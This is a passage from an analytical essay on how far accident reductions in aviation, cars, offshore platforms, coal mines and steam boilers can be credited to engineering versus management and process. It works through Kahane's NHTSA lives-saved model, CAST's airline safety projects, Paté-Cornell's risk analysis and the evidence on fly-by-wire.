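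The remedies were just as mixed. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. Regulators required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator, and Congress changed the law on aircraft certification. The new software made the MAX safer, but only better certification could stop a similar fault from reaching the next aircraft. This would be hard to record in HFACS, which has a category for poorly designed equipment but whose upper levels describe the organisation that operates the aircraft, not those that build or certify it.

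### Hindsight and the choice of where to stop

Accident investigators examine a crew's decisions already knowing how the flight ended. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006) discusses an American Airlines crew who approached Little Rock in 1999 with lightning near the airport and a storm cell on their radar. The crew could not know at the time whether they could land safely ahead of the storm, though their decision to continue looks reckless after the crash. Other crews make similar approaches and land without trouble, but nobody writes reports about those flights.

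*Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how bad design leads to error, observes that investigators typically stop looking for causes when they reach the pilot, doctor or other person operating the system. The records can encourage this. If a badly designed machine mishandles a user's attempt to correct a mistake, its log will show the wrong instruction as if the user had intended it.

Johnson and Holloway point out that we can trace pressure on a crew to a manager, from the manager to the regulator, and from the regulator to the politicians who limited its powers. Investigators have small staffs and no agreed method for deciding which of these links matter, so a count of causes usually gives most weight to whoever was closest to the crash.

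Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, sees the same habit in responses to AI failures. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. Uber committed to building a safety management system for its test vehicles. Macrae wants AI to have investigators like those in aviation, who look for lessons at every level without assigning blame.

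### Accidents that never happened

The most serious gap in the record is that it leaves out accidents that somebody or something prevented. Suppose an airline's equipment develops 1,000 dangerous faults a year, and its pilots correct 990 of them. They respond badly to the other ten, and the aircraft crash. Investigators could reasonably find pilot error in 100% of the crashes, even though the pilots prevented 990 others.

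The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same 737 MAX developed the same fault with a different crew. They switched off the motor that was moving the tail, flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out important symptoms, and the aircraft went back into service. Accident statistics include only the second flight.

Accident investigations also miss engineering successes. When a terrain alarm sounds and the crew climb away, there is no accident to investigate. Airlines have begun to fill part of this gap by analysing ordinary flights. Baker and colleagues describe databases that record threats such as bad weather and radio congestion, and whether the crew noticed and managed them. These databases come closer to measuring what prevents accidents, but it is still hard to tell how many of the threats would have ended in a crash.

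### Leveson's critique, and the case for coding

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to explaining an accident by finding the link that failed. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) recounts that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and that pilots got most of the blame. During the same period, the Air Force was developing ballistic missiles, which had no pilots to blame. Within 18 months of the Atlas F entering service, four of the 71 missiles had blown up in their silos.

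One missile silo was lost because its designers chose the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, and did not consider that the crew would have to lower it again, still full of fuel, if it was not launched. Leveson argues that serious accidents can happen while every component works as specified, because safety depends on how the parts, including the people, fit together. A list of failed components or mistaken individuals will miss accidents of this kind.

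Leveson's alternative, system safety, is to look for hazards from the earliest stage of a project, when designers can still remove them cheaply. This is partly management and partly engineering, because the search for hazards is a management procedure but much of the result is a changed design.

Shappell and Wiegmann argue that without a consistent set of categories, safety research follows fashion and the interests of individual researchers. Their coding found patterns that a reader of single reports could miss. Among commuter flights, half of the fatal accidents in poor visibility involved a violation, often by a pilot who knowingly flew into cloud under rules meant for clear weather. Findings like this would help a regulator with limited money decide what to work on. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US airlines, manufacturers and regulators, has likewise used accident data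 to choose its priorities.

This is a good defence of using coding to find where the problem is, but a weaker one of using it to predict what will work. Shappell and colleagues found that the mix of errors hardly changed over 13 years. They could not tell whether safety programmes had reduced every type of error equally or had no lasting effect on any, because both would leave the percentages the same.

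The value of coding past accidents also depends on future ones resembling them. Leveson accepts that learning from accidents has worked well for airliners, because their basic design changes slowly. It is less reliable when the technology is new or when a danger has not yet caused a loss. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, at a cost of more than $1.2 billion. The programme's risk analysis covered only problems from earlier launches. It rated the step that failed, setting a software constant, as low risk because it had never gone wrong before.

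## Calculated shares in cars, airlines and offshore platforms

Accident records leave out prevented crashes, but researchers can try to calculate how many there were. Charles Kahane, who worked for the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did this in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015). He covered American cars and light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans) between 1960 and 2012, and compared the effect of safer vehicles with that of everything else that changed on the roads.

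### Kahane's model of lives saved

By 2014 NHTSA had published 82 evaluations of vehicle safety standards and technologies. A typical evaluation compared deaths in vehicles built just before and just after a model gained a new device. Each result therefore measures what the device added to a vehicle that already had the earlier devices.

Kahane explains the model with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles. Their cars have 1960 technology, and none of the drivers wears a belt. The model then adds three devices in the order in which carmakers introduced them:

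1. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which cushion the driver's impact with the wheel, cut deaths by 12.1%, from 1,000 to 879.
2. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if every driver wears one, cut the remaining deaths by 42%, from 879 to 510.
3. Frontal air bags cut the deaths that are left by 25.3%, from 510 to 381.

The actual calculation works backwards from deaths, because the government's database of fatal crashes lists only crashes in which somebody died. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with all three devices, the model's estimate is that 510 would have died without air bags, 879 without air bags or belts, and 1,000 without any of the three. By this estimate, the devices saved 619 other drivers, the difference between 1,000 and 381. Nobody can identify these drivers, and Kahane calls the inference "a leap of faith".

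The model repeats this for every recorded death since 1975, removing whichever devices would have helped in that seat and that type of crash. Kahane had to reconstruct the records for earlier years from national totals, but those years account for less than 3% of the lives saved. The total for 1960 to 2012 is 613,501 lives saved, with the annual number rising from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share of total |
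|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 7% |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 7% |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | 5% |
| Everything else in the model | 52,041 | 8% |

The order in which the model removes the devices changes each device's share but not the total. Air bags get credit for 129 of the 1,000 drivers because they came last. They would get credit for 253 if they had come first and worked equally well without the other two devices.

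NHTSA's official estimate for seat belts shows how much the choice of question matters. It says that belts saved 12,174 people in 2012, while Kahane's model gives 15,485. The official figure removes only the belts and leaves every other device in the car. Applying both rules to the 1,000 drivers gives a similar contrast:

| Device | Lives saved in Kahane's order | Extra deaths if only this device were missing |
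|---|---|---|
| Steering column | 121 | 52 |
| Belt | 369 | 276 |
| Air bag | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 619 | 457 |

In the machine example, removing one measure at a time gave shares that added up to 180%, because the law was useless without the device. Here the shares add up to 74%, because car safety devices partly duplicate each other. When one is removed, the others still protect the driver.

### Vehicles against everything else

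In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks, which travelled 662 billion miles that year. In 2012, 21,696 people died in them over 2,653 billion miles. The death rate per mile fell by 81%.

Kahane measures how much safer vehicles had become by dividing actual deaths by the number the model predicts without any of the devices. In 2012 there were 21,696 deaths, 44% of the predicted 49,214, which gives a vehicle index of 44. With the same drivers, roads and medical care, the average vehicle on the road in 2012 was 56% less deadly than one with 1950s technology.

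Dividing the index for the whole death rate (19) by the vehicle index (44) gives 0.43, or an index of 43 for everything else. Kahane concludes that vehicle safety and everything else made "almost identical contributions".

The two reductions, 56% and 57%, add up to more than 100% because the factors multiply: 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can use them to split the fall into shares that add up to 100%. The vehicle share is:

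ln(0.44) / [ln(0.44) + ln(0.43)] = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.84) = 49%

The same formula gives very different answers for different periods.

| Period | Vehicle index | Index for everything else | Vehicle share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1983 | 100 to 87 | 100 to 51 | 17% |
| 1983–2012 | 87 to 44 | 51 to 43 | 80% |
| 1960–2012 | 100 to 44 | 100 to 43 | 49% |

New devices took years to spread because most drivers kept their old cars. In 1975 many vehicles on the road predated the first federal safety standards of 1968. Meanwhile, the large generation born after the Second World War was growing out of its most dangerous driving years, and the government was building the Interstate highways.

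The 80% also depends on the start and end dates. Starting in 1980 instead of 1983 lowers the vehicle share to about 63%, since deaths per mile dropped sharply in the early 1980s, perhaps because of high fuel prices and an economic slowdown. Ending in 2007 instead of 2012 raises it to about 100%, because the modeled death rate without the devices was almost the same in 2007 as in 1983. Moving either date by a few years can therefore change the share more than most disagreements about how well the devices work.

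### Why neither index measures process

It would be easy to read the 49% as the share due to engineering and the other 51% as the share due to management, rules and training. But "everything else" is a remainder, and it includes several changes that were not safety measures of either kind:

- The share of Americans living outside metropolitan areas fell from 37% in 1960 to 17% in 2010. Urban roads have about half the death rate per mile of similar rural roads.
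- Women rose from 42% of licensed drivers in 1965 to 50% in 2010. Up to the age of 50, they have about 40% fewer fatal crashes per mile than men of the same age.
- Drivers under 25 fell from 22% of the total in 1969 to 13% in 2009.

The remainder also includes a lot of engineering. Guardrails and motorways protect drivers through the design of their surroundings. Interstate highways' share of traffic rose from 3.7% in 1960 to 24.3% in 2010, and their death rate per mile is half that of other major roads. Faster ambulances and better surgery are also part of the remainder.

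Some process measures, such as speed limits and campaigns against drunk driving, belong to the remainder. Alcohol-impaired drivers accounted for more than 40% of driving deaths in 1984 and 31% in 2012. This improvement is hard to see in the index because other changes had the opposite effect, including a growing number of older drivers, who are more likely to die in a crash. The flat index between 1983 and 2007 therefore doesn't show that process measures achieved nothing.

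The most important process measure in the vehicle index is seat belt laws, which American states began to pass in the mid-1980s. Most states had one by 1987. Cars had been fitted with belts for years, but many drivers didn't wear them. The number of lives that belts saved each year rose from 1,151 in 1984 to 5,971 in 1988. This was the only sudden improvement in the vehicle index in 52 years, and new equipment contributed little to it.

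Kahane counts these lives under vehicle technology because the effect of the laws is "implicitly and inseparably" part of the effect of the belts. That is reasonable for a study of vehicle standards, but the laws are process measures, so the vehicle share does not measure the effect of engineering alone.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters by moving the whole fall in the vehicle index between 1984 and 1988, from 86 to 75, from vehicles to process. The vehicle share for 1983 to 2012 then drops from 80% to 64%. This takes slightly too much from engineering for those four years, since about a quarter of the extra lives saved each year came from devices other than belts. But it also leaves out the later rise in belt use, which passed 50% only around 1991 and reached 86% in 2012.

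Process also influenced car design. NHTSA has published crash-test results for new models since 1979, to inform buyers. After studying the results, some carmakers made belts spool out less in a crash, stiffened the seats and kept the steering wheel further from the driver's head. In head-on collisions between two cars, belted drivers of 1983–86 models had a 20% lower risk of death than those in 1979–82 models. The model counts the resulting lives saved as due to the vehicle, although publishing the test scores appears to have prompted many of the changes.

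### How much of the model is judgement

Kahane's estimates for individual devices rest on crash data more than on opinion. For example, NHTSA's study of crash-test scores compared the two cars in the same head-on collision, which largely removes differences in how carefully people drive. The model includes a device only if NHTSA found a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

Judgement matters more when the model combines the devices. Kahane had to choose the order in which to remove them, and to assume that police records correctly show whether the dead were wearing belts. Belt use was unknown for 14% of deaths, so the model estimates it from similar cases. Kahane also assumed that people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the devices, but doubts this, since a public facing 60,000 deaths a year might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

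The method also favours changes whose effects are easy to measure. Air bags arrive in a given model in a given year, so researchers can compare cars built before and after. A campaign against drunk driving reaches everyone gradually, and Kahane notes that NHTSA has no comparable set of estimates for such programmes. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of engineering separately, but the effects of most process measures are counted only as part of the remainder.

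A separate dispute is how much credit the regulator deserves for the equipment. Kahane attributes 547,938 of the lives saved, or 89%, to devices that met a federal standard already in force, and the rest to voluntary improvements. Some carmakers would probably have fitted those devices without a standard. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates out the standards that carmakers met voluntarily, and attributes 63% of the net benefits from 1968 to 2019 to the government's requirements. This share is calculated in money and includes injuries and property damage, so it is not directly comparable with the 89%.

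The overall benefits are large under either rule. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019 and cost about $1 trillion.

### Scoring airline safety projects against past accidents

Airline accidents are too rare for NHTSA's approach. Researchers cannot compare hundreds of fatal crashes before and after a change in pilot training, so the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) asked experts how each change would have affected past accidents.

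American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997 that killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and government and industry formed CAST in 1997 to pursue it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part in the work for more than a decade, describes the method in AeroSafety World (2007).

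CAST began with controlled flight into terrain. A team of experts took ten well-documented accidents, wrote out the sequence of events in each and listed what had gone wrong, including problems missing from the official reports. They proposed 106 remedies and scored how effective each would be. A second team considered whether each was technically possible, affordable, practical for airlines, quick enough, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public. Other teams did the same for other types of accident, and listed 292 possible remedies for loss of control in flight.

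The experts combined the best ideas into fewer projects. To rank the projects, a permanent group of analysts gave every accident in CAST's records a severity score and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident. The analysts then adjusted their estimates as airlines carried out the projects.

For example, suppose the record contains only two accidents, a crash into a mountain, with a severity score of 80, and a runway collision, with a score of 20. The experts judge that a terrain alarm would have cut the risk of the first by 90%, and that better taxiing procedures would have cut the risk of the second by 50%. The estimated reduction in total risk is then (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) / 100, or 82%.

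By the end of the US government's 2007 financial year, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had developed 65 safety projects and completed 40. Using accidents from 1987 to 2000, its analysts estimated that the projects had removed 73% of the risk by then. CAST estimated their cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. It rejected some other proposals because they would have cost a great deal and added little safety.

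### Comparing the 73% with the 83%

Matthews writes that the risk of fatal accidents "declined 73 percent", a figure the analysts estimated rather than counted from later accidents. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a larger observed fall of 83% in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

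If we took both figures at face value, CAST would have reduced the risk from 100 to 27 and everything else from 27 to 17. CAST's share of the credit under the logarithmic formula would then be about 74%. This split is unreliable because the categories overlap. CAST's projects included new aircraft designs and cockpit equipment, and US regulations separately required one of the most important devices, the improved terrain-warning system. That system could therefore count as a CAST project, a regulation or a feature of a new aircraft.

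The 73% also has no comparison group. Some manufacturers and airlines would have made these changes without CAST, perhaps a few years later. The government and the industry also set up the team after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat even without any changes.

### What CAST's projects changed

Matthews gives the reduction in risk for each type of accident, but not for each project. CAST prepared a cost-benefit summary of its projects on runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the side or end of a runway, but marked the 2014 report as not for distribution. The published descriptions still show what kinds of measures the experts chose.

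| Type of accident | Mainly equipment | Mainly procedures and training |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and landing | Aircraft design, better cockpit equipment | Crew training, maintenance procedures, company policy and culture |
| Loss of control in flight | Automation, displays, protection against dangerous manoeuvres, design for icing | Standard procedures, risk management, training in automation and advanced manoeuvres |
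| Runway collisions | Ground radar, moving maps, on-board alerts | Procedures for pilots and ground vehicles, controller training |
| Turbulence | Some cabin design | Avoidance practices, better information, pilot training, cabin procedures |

Neither column dominates, but the number of projects is a poor measure of how much risk each removed. Many of the equipment projects, such as moving maps, also depend on the crew. Flight-envelope protection is closer to pure engineering, because the aircraft itself resists a dangerous manoeuvre.

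Terrain-warning equipment is the most likely source of the largest single reduction, since the FAA includes it among the technologies that have virtually eliminated crashes into terrain in US passenger flying. But the equipment later needed support from management processes. The FAA and the airlines learned from voluntary reports and shared flight data that pilots thought some alarms were wrong or too cautious and were becoming less responsive to them. CAST developed two projects to reduce the unnecessary alarms, and pilots then reported fewer of them.

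The turbulence projects relied mostly on procedures, so they better show the effect of process alone. Matthews reports that turbulence accidents appear to have become less frequent after the projects began in 2003. Turbulence caused the largest share of serious injuries but had killed only four people in 50 years, so preventing these accidents would hardly change CAST's estimate of fatality risk.

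CAST itself is a process measure. Like the reporting programme in the machine example, it could be credited with the whole 73%, including the part that came from equipment, if nobody else would have made the changes.

Almost every step before the final arithmetic relied on expert judgement. The experts had to decide what caused each accident, what might have prevented it and how likely the remedy was to work. A process chart from FAA (2022) includes the steps "Agree on problems and interventions" and "Achieve consensus on priorities". Agreement among manufacturers, airlines, unions and regulators gives some protection against any one group's bias. But these organisations were estimating the success of their own programme, and they may share mistaken assumptions.

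### Adding management to a risk calculation

Engineers can also estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. In probabilistic risk analysis, they list the ways a system can fail and calculate the probability of each from the reliability of the system's components and operators. This is useful for systems such as offshore oil platforms, where a company cannot wait for enough disasters to compare designs.

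*Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (Paté-Cornell, 1990) extended this method by adding the probability that an organisation makes an error and fails to correct it, and the effect of that error on the structure. Paté-Cornell argued that engineers tend to look for technical remedies partly because of how they analyse failures. If a calculation includes beams, waves and valves but no managers, the only way to improve the result is to change the beams or valves.

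In symbols, the probability of failure is the sum of P(error) × P(failure given that error) over all the possible errors, including the case of no error. Consider an invented group of platforms in which designers make a serious mistake in 20% of cases, and a design review catches half of the mistakes. That leaves 10% of the platforms with a flaw. A sound platform fails once in 10,000 years on average, and a flawed one 20 times as often. Over 10,000 platform-years, we should expect:

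0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 failures

Now suppose a better review catches nine mistakes out of ten, so only 2% of the platforms keep a flaw. The expected number becomes:

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 failures

The better review cuts the risk by 52% without any change to the standard design. A company could also reduce the risk by adding steel, but it would have to strengthen every platform because it does not know which ones have a flaw.

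Paté-Cornell studied the most common form of this choice for jacket platforms, whose decks stand on a steel frame fixed to the seabed. She estimated that improving the design review, a management measure, would cost about a hundredth as much as getting the same gain in reliability from more steel.

A later paper, Paté-Cornell and Bea's *Management Errors and System Reliability* (1992), helps to explain the difference. It attributes only about 5% of the probability of failure to loads much higher than the platform was designed for, such as those from an extreme storm. It traces other failures to errors in design, construction and operation.

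Some of the other 95% may not come from management, because an error may be one engineer's slip. Paté-Cornell and Bea say only that such errors are "often rooted" in management decisions. A stronger frame can also survive some design errors, so the 5% is not a limit on the gains from stronger structures. A design review prevents an accident only when engineers correct the drawings, so the improvement ends up in the structure.

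Organisations can also contribute to offshore failures that waves don't cause. In July 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* (Paté-Cornell, 1993) works backwards from the physical events to the decisions that made them more likely, and from those decisions to the organisation. It traces most of the errors to the organisation's structure, procedures and culture. Like any accident investigation, this analysis is open to hindsight bias, whereas the calculation for jacket platforms estimates failures before they happen.

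Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck also applied the approach to the heat-resistant tiles that protected the space shuttle during re-entry. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. Maintenance crews could therefore reduce the risk by checking the most critical tiles first, without changing the tiles themselves.

Few companies keep reliable statistics on how often their managers make serious mistakes, which weakens all these calculations. Experts have to estimate how common the errors are, how many a review would catch and how much each would weaken the structure. Paté-Cornell describes the resulting estimates of organisational benefits as "coarse". In the invented example, the better review cuts the risk by 52% if designers make serious mistakes in 20% of cases, but by 26% if they make them in 5%.

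Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. If reviews cost a hundredth as much as steel for the same estimated benefit, they would still be the better purchase even if the experts had overestimated their benefit tenfold. The estimated share of total risk that comes from management has no such margin, because any error in the experts' probabilities changes it directly.

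## New equipment and long historical records

We could also judge how much engineering contributed by comparing accident rates for old and new equipment, or by checking whether deaths fell after a device was introduced. Neither method needs experts to estimate probabilities, but both can mislead because other things usually change at the same time as the equipment.

### Four generations of jets

Airbus sorts Western-built jets into four generations according to the technology in their design.

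| Generation | From | Main technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | Boeing 727, Airbus A300 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | Boeing 757, most 737s |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with flight-envelope protection | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 |

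An aircraft's generation depends on its technology, not on when it entered service. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 but belongs to generation 3 because it lacks the protection that defines generation 4.

Between 2016 and 2025, generation 3 jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and generation 4 jets had 0.04. The difference is larger for loss of control in flight, which caused about a third of fatal accidents over the past 20 years. Airbus puts generation 4's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91% below generation 3's and attributes the difference to flight-envelope protection. *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, an earlier Airbus version with data to 2023, gave 90%.

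### How flight-envelope protection works

Loss of control often begins with a stall. A wing produces lift as long as the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is shallow enough. If the pilot raises the nose too far, the air stops following the top of the wing, lift drops and the aircraft starts to fall. Older aircraft warn of this, but a pilot who keeps pulling back can still stall them.

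In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus (2023) lists the limits the computers enforce on angle of attack, speed, steepness of climb or descent, bank and the load on the structure. If a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only as far as the wing can safely bear. They can also increase engine thrust if the aircraft is running out of speed. The protection still works after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures disable part or all of it.

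*Recovery Program* (Newman, 2013) offers evidence from outside the manufacturers. Newman, an engineer and test pilot, reviewed 207 airline accidents and incidents between 1981 and 2010 in which the crew lost control or came close to it. Of these, 64 involved a stall, but none of the stalled airliners had working stall protection. Only one was fly-by-wire, and a sensor failure had disabled its protection. That description fits Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, killing 228 people.

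Newman does not say how many flights the fly-by-wire aircraft made, so these counts don't give a rate. They are still persuasive because the kind of accident the device should prevent happened only when it was not working. Fly-by-wire also brought new faults, including software that made the controls too sensitive or changed flight modes at the wrong moment.

### The aircraft or the airline

Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, probably their busiest year, so they can't have made many more than 200 million over the decade. A rate of 0.04 per million flights therefore means fewer than ten fatal accidents. That rate omits the 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 jet, and including it would raise the rate by more than a tenth.

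However, chance is a poor explanation for the loss-of-control figures. Generation 4 had no fatal accidents of this type in the decade, while generation 3 had 0.06 per million flights. At generation 3's rate, even 100 million flights would have led to about six accidents, and the probability of none would be e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. But Don Bateman, who developed the terrain alarm and did not sell airliners, reached a similar figure. FlightGlobal reported that he found loss of control ten times more likely in aircraft without fly-by-wire.

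A bigger problem is that both comparisons could reflect a selection effect, where the organisations that adopt a measure were already safer. Richer and better-run airlines may buy newer aircraft. A commentary in Crikey on an earlier Airbus report notes that the oldest aircraft types tend to stay in service in places where safety oversight may be weak. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death is higher in some regions for all the airlines that fly there. Some of the apparent danger of older designs may therefore come from airports, air traffic control or regulators.

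Something of this kind seems to be happening with runway accidents. Airbus reports that generation 4 aircraft have a 60% lower rate of fatal runway excursions than generation 3, and points to systems that warn pilots when they are likely to overrun. But only 18% of the world fleet had Airbus's overrun system in 2025. Even if all of those aircraft were generation 4, they would make up only about three in ten generation 4 aircraft, so a perfect system could explain at most half of the 60% difference. The rest must come from other features of the aircraft, or from who flies them and where.

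### The 737 and the A320

A fairer test compares aircraft that do the same job. The Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320 compete for the same airlines and routes, but only the A320 has full flight-envelope protection. Boeing publishes each aircraft's lifetime rate of accidents that killed someone, on board or outside, and left the aircraft beyond repair.

| Aircraft | In service from | Generation | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
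|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-300, -400, -500 | 1984 | 3 | 21 | 0.27 |
| A320 family, original engines | 1988 | 4 | 14 | 0.07 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 1997 | 3 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2017 | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |

The 737s introduced in 1997 have less than a third of the fatal rate of those from 1984, although both belong to generation 3. The later 737s also have almost the same rate as the A320. They lack flight-envelope protection, so other influences must have made them safer, and those influences may also explain part of generation 4's advantage.

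The table does not rule out a real benefit from the protection. With only 14 and 11 accidents, the true rates of the A320 and the 1997 family could differ by a factor of two. The lifetimes also cover different years. The figures include every type of accident, so the A320 could have avoided stalls while having more accidents of other kinds.

Wild (2024), in *Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences*, counts 25 fatal accidents for the 737 between 2008 and 2019 and 11 for the A320 family, a ratio of 2.3. But 737s made 4.2 times as many flights as the A320 family in 2006 and 1.7 times as many in 2019, so the difference in traffic would produce roughly this ratio. The count mixes old and new 737s and does not adjust for differences between airlines. Wild also finds more runway excursions than expected for the 737 and suggests that the airports it flies to could be the reason.

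The best comparison would follow one airline that flew both generations over the same routes in the same years, with the same management and similar training, but crashes are too rare for this. At generation 3's rate, an airline making a million flights a year would have a fatal loss-of-control accident about once in 17 years. Researchers would instead have to count warning signs in flight recordings, such as very low speeds or steep banks. A comparison within one region could use more flights, but would need to adjust for differences between airlines. Neither kind of study seems to have been published.

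For now, there is good evidence that flight-envelope protection prevents stalls, mainly from Newman's findings. The gap between 0.14 and 0.04 is much weaker evidence of how many lives the protection has saved.

### Roof bolts in American coal mines

In one coal mining case, the equipment and the rules for using it arrived about 20 years apart. According to Mark and Barczak's *The Impact of Ground Control Research*, falling rock killed about 50,000 American coal miners in the 20th century, more than all other underground accidents combined.

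Miners traditionally held up the roof with timber posts, which carry weight only after the rock above has begun to fail. A roof bolt is a steel rod, usually three to six feet long, anchored in a hole drilled into the roof. It ties layers of rock together or hangs a weak layer from a stronger one, so the rock helps support itself. Bolts also leave the floor clear for machinery, which often knocked posts over.

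*The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)* (Mark, 2002) describes how bolts spread quickly after 1948. Early results looked excellent. Over five years at five Alabama mines, 19% of the coal came from under bolted roofs, but only one of 49 roof-fall deaths involved bolts. In 1954 the US Bureau of Mines estimated that the death rate under timber was 5.5 times the rate under bolts.

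By 1957, more than half of underground soft coal came from under bolted roofs. If the Bureau's ratio had held everywhere, moving half of production from timber supports to bolts would have cut the death rate by about 41%. Instead, the rate reached its post-war peak in 1960.

One reason was that more than half of the deaths happened between the last row of supports and the coal face, where neither bolts nor posts protected anyone. Bolts had also spread to mines with no strong layer of rock to anchor them in, so the early successes did not reliably predict later results.

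Mine operators also used fewer or shorter bolts as they gained confidence. One mine went from four five-foot bolts per row to three four-foot bolts. About 6% of the newly bolted roof collapsed, which the operator considered acceptable. Mark argues that competition pushed companies to use bolts to produce coal more cheaply while accepting the same risk as before.

Roof-fall deaths fell from about 400 a year in 1948 to about 100 in 1968, but the number of miners fell almost as fast, so each miner's risk hardly changed. A chart of deaths alone would have made bolts look very effective.

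### What changed after 1968

In November 1968 an explosion at the Farmington mine in West Virginia killed 78 miners. Congress passed a new safety law the following year. It required every mine to follow an approved roof-control plan, banned work under unsupported roofs except to install supports, and gave federal inspectors much stronger powers. Within eight years the death rate from roof falls had dropped by about two-thirds.

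Mark (2024), in *The Road to Zero*, examined reports on the 55 fatal roof falls at larger mines in 1968. He attributed 32 (58%) to poor safety culture, meaning blatant breaches of well-known rules, usually by people working beyond the last support. He attributed the other 23 to inadequate technology. By 1975–76, a miner's risk from blatant breaches had fallen to about a fifth of its 1968 level, and the risk from inadequate technology to about half.

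If we set the 1968 risk at 100, the part due to breaches fell from 58 to about 12 and the part due to technology fell from 42 to about 21. Fewer breaches therefore account for 46 points of the 67-point drop, or roughly 70%.

Much of the other 30% also depended on management. Protective canopies on machines saved some lives, but Mark attributes most of that 30% to greater use of existing technology. The number of bolts per ton of coal rose by about 40% in the five years after Farmington. Bolts are an engineering measure, but companies installed enough of them only after a disaster and a new law.

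The 70% figure depends on one researcher's reading of accident reports. Equipment can also protect people even when someone blatantly breaks the rules. Mark estimates that canopies could have saved 15 of the 61 people killed at the larger mines in 1968, and nearly half of those 15 were breaking the rules.

Following the rules could also be dangerous, because miners had to go under unsupported roof to set temporary posts. Nine died doing this in 1975 and 1976, compared with one in 1968. Manufacturers solved the problem with a powered support attached to the bolting machine. West Virginia required these supports from 1981. A national rule took effect in 1988, when three-quarters of the country's bolting machines already had them.

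Better equipment mattered more in the later decades. The death rate from large roof collapses barely changed between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s. Mines then began to use long, flexible cable bolts, which can reach stronger rock. Annual use rose from about one million bolts to more than four million between 2005 and 2013, and reported large collapses fell by 70% while production stayed about the same. In 2016, for the first time, no miner died in a roof fall in an American bituminous coal mine.

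### Steam boilers

The history of steam boilers is harder to interpret because the main changes overlapped. The US Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required steamboats to have pressure-tested boilers and licensed engineers. Explosions continued, and in 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. A year later, investors in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured.

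Over the next few decades, boilermakers replaced wrought iron with steel, which was more uniform. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced rules for boiler construction two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Electric motors were meanwhile replacing steam engines in many factories, so fewer people worked near a boiler.

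Boiler explosions became rare during the 20th century, but inspection, better steel, the codes and the move to electricity could each explain part of the decline. These changes also affected one another. The Brockton boiler had a crack in a lap seam, where one plate overlapped another and hid the damage from inspectors. The 1915 code required a different kind of joint on larger boilers, which made the boilers stronger and removed a place where cracks could go unseen, so inspectors could rely more on what they saw.

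Because states adopted boiler codes at different times, researchers could use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the codes from that of other changes. They would compare the change in explosion rates in states that adopted a code with the change over the same years in states that had not. To calculate those rates, they would need the number of boilers in each state as well as the number of explosions. Better steel and electric motors reached both groups of states, so they would bias the comparison only if they spread faster in one group.

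### What a long series can show about timing

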